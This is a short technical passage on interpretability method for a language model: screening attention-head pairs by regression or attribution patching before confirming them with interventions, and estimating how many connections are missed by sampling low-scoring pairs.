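There are many more possible connections between smaller components. With 32 heads in each of 32 layers, there are 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, and path patching would have to test each pair on many texts. A regression needs only one run per text, which records all the heads. This justifies screening the pairs with regression and then intervening on the best candidates, provided that the regression predicts what the later component adds and accounts for token identity and shared context. The interventions should use new texts, because the highest of half a million scores will be partly due to chance.

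There are other ways to screen besides regression. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large parts of the model, such as the residual stream at one layer, then moving to smaller ones. They also mention attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of many patches at once. When gradients are available, attribution patching seems a better first choice than regression because it estimates an effect instead of a correlation, though it can miss strongly nonlinear effects.

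Intervening on a random sample of low-scoring pairs is also worthwhile, whichever screen the experimenter uses. If none of 100 such pairs shows an effect, probably fewer than 3 per cent of the low-scoring pairs are missed connections. But 3 per cent of half a million pairs is about 15,000, so this result would not show that the selected connections are the only ones.
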